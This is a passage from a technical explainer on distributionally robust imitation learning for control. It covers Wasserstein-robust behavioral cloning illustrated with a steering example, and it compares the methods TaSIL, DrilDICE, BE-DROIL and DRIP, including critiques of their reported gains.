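Once ε exceeds 0.1, the minimum is at k = 0, so the robust policy never steers back. If a crosswind pushes the car sideways by 0.1 per step, the driver's policy keeps it within 0.2 of the center, while the robust policy is 2.0 off after 20 steps. If the adversary may also move the actions, k stays at 0.5 until ε reaches about 0.22 and then shrinks. In either case, a ball intended to make the policy robust can weaken the corrections that would have kept the car near the demonstrations.

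Choosing a radius in advance is also hard, because the states the learner reaches depend on the policy it learns. A steady drift of 0.1 per step puts the states of a 20-step trip at a total distance of 19 from the recording. A better policy would need a much smaller radius.

The learner needs information about how the expert recovers. DAgger, an interactive method, gets it by having the expert label the states the learner visits. Taylor series imitation learning (TaSIL) matches the derivatives of the expert's policy as well as its actions. In the steering example, the derivative at a single state shows that k = 0.5. TaSIL assumes that the expert's own system is stable, so that small errors in the input cause only small deviations in the state. It also needs the derivatives, which recordings of a human driver don't supply.

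Aboudonia and Hovakimyan combine TaSIL with a Wasserstein ball around each expert state. Their Taylor expansion changes the expert's action along with the state, so in the steering example the worst-case loss is zero at k = 0.5 for any radius. They center the balls on the expert's path because the learner's path is unknown before training, and they suggest a larger radius to cover the difference. Their experiment, one of the few recent tests of Wasserstein-robust cloning, uses a simulated drone that must avoid unsafe regions.

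### Robustness to other changes

Three related methods keep the expert's recorded actions as the standard and let something else vary. Two of them use f-divergences, which compare probabilities point by point and include the KL divergence.

| Method | What varies | Set | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrilDICE | The weight of each recorded state | State distributions that the dynamics can produce, kept near the data by an f-divergence penalty | Highest average score in 17 of 18 rebalanced datasets and 11 of 12 with uneven sampling over time |
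| BE-DROIL | The transition probabilities | Distributions of state, action and next state that satisfy a balance equation, in an f-divergence ball | More stable returns than cloning and an earlier robust method on three of four simulated robots |
| DRIP | The learner's errors, and disturbances or model errors | No set during training, but a Wasserstein bound on how far the real states stray | A separate bound on the imitation gap for each source of error |

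DrilDICE, from *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, addresses recordings that overrepresent some states, perhaps because a camera failed more often on certain roads. It gives more weight to states where the current policy errs and to states that lead to them, then repeats the cloning with these weights. In a four-room grid world, the researchers raised one room's share of the data from 9% to 40%. Over the worst quarter of episodes, DrilDICE averaged 80 and plain cloning averaged 55, on a scale where the expert scores 100.

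It is less clear that worst-case weighting explains these gains. The paper assumes a deterministic expert, so the data contain one action per state, and reweighting can't add another. Only the expert's own state distribution then exactly satisfies the constraint that the dynamics can produce it. The adversary has no other distribution to choose, so weighting for the worst case or the best case should give the same result. In one test on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, worst-case weighting scored 74 and best-case weighting scored 8. The difference must come largely from approximating the constraint with neural networks and limited samples. The choice of divergence also matters. With a different one, DrilDICE did worse than plain cloning in four of six rebalanced tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

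BE-DROIL, from *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, trains a policy to handle changes in the dynamics. The paper shows that if each transition distribution changes by at most ρ′ in total variation, the distribution of state, action and next state changes by at most ρ′/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, a 1% change in the transitions already gives a bound of 1, the largest value total variation can take. BE-DROIL then replaces this bound with an f-divergence ball and reweights the recorded transitions.

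Reweighting the recordings cannot add outcomes they don't contain, such as a skid on a wet road when every recording comes from a dry one. If the original dynamics are deterministic, each state and action has only one recorded outcome, and the balance equation again leaves a single possible distribution. The benefits in the simulations are therefore hard to attribute to the exact worst case. BE-DROIL held up well when gravity, joint stiffness or motor strength changed, but did worse on HalfCheetah under extra damping and friction. It used one set of tuning parameters for all four robots, whereas the earlier robust method used separate settings for each.

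DRIP is the layered controller in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*. A TaSIL policy issues commands, and an adaptive controller beneath it corrects for disturbances and modelling errors. The adaptive controller predicts the next state, estimates the disturbance from the difference between the predicted and measured states, and subtracts a smoothed version of that estimate from the command. Under regularity conditions, this keeps the distribution of real states within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the distribution the nominal model predicts. One can then bound the policy's errors separately, as if the nominal model were correct. In a car, the adaptive controller could counter a crosswind that steering can offset, but it would not correct a policy that had learned to tailgate.
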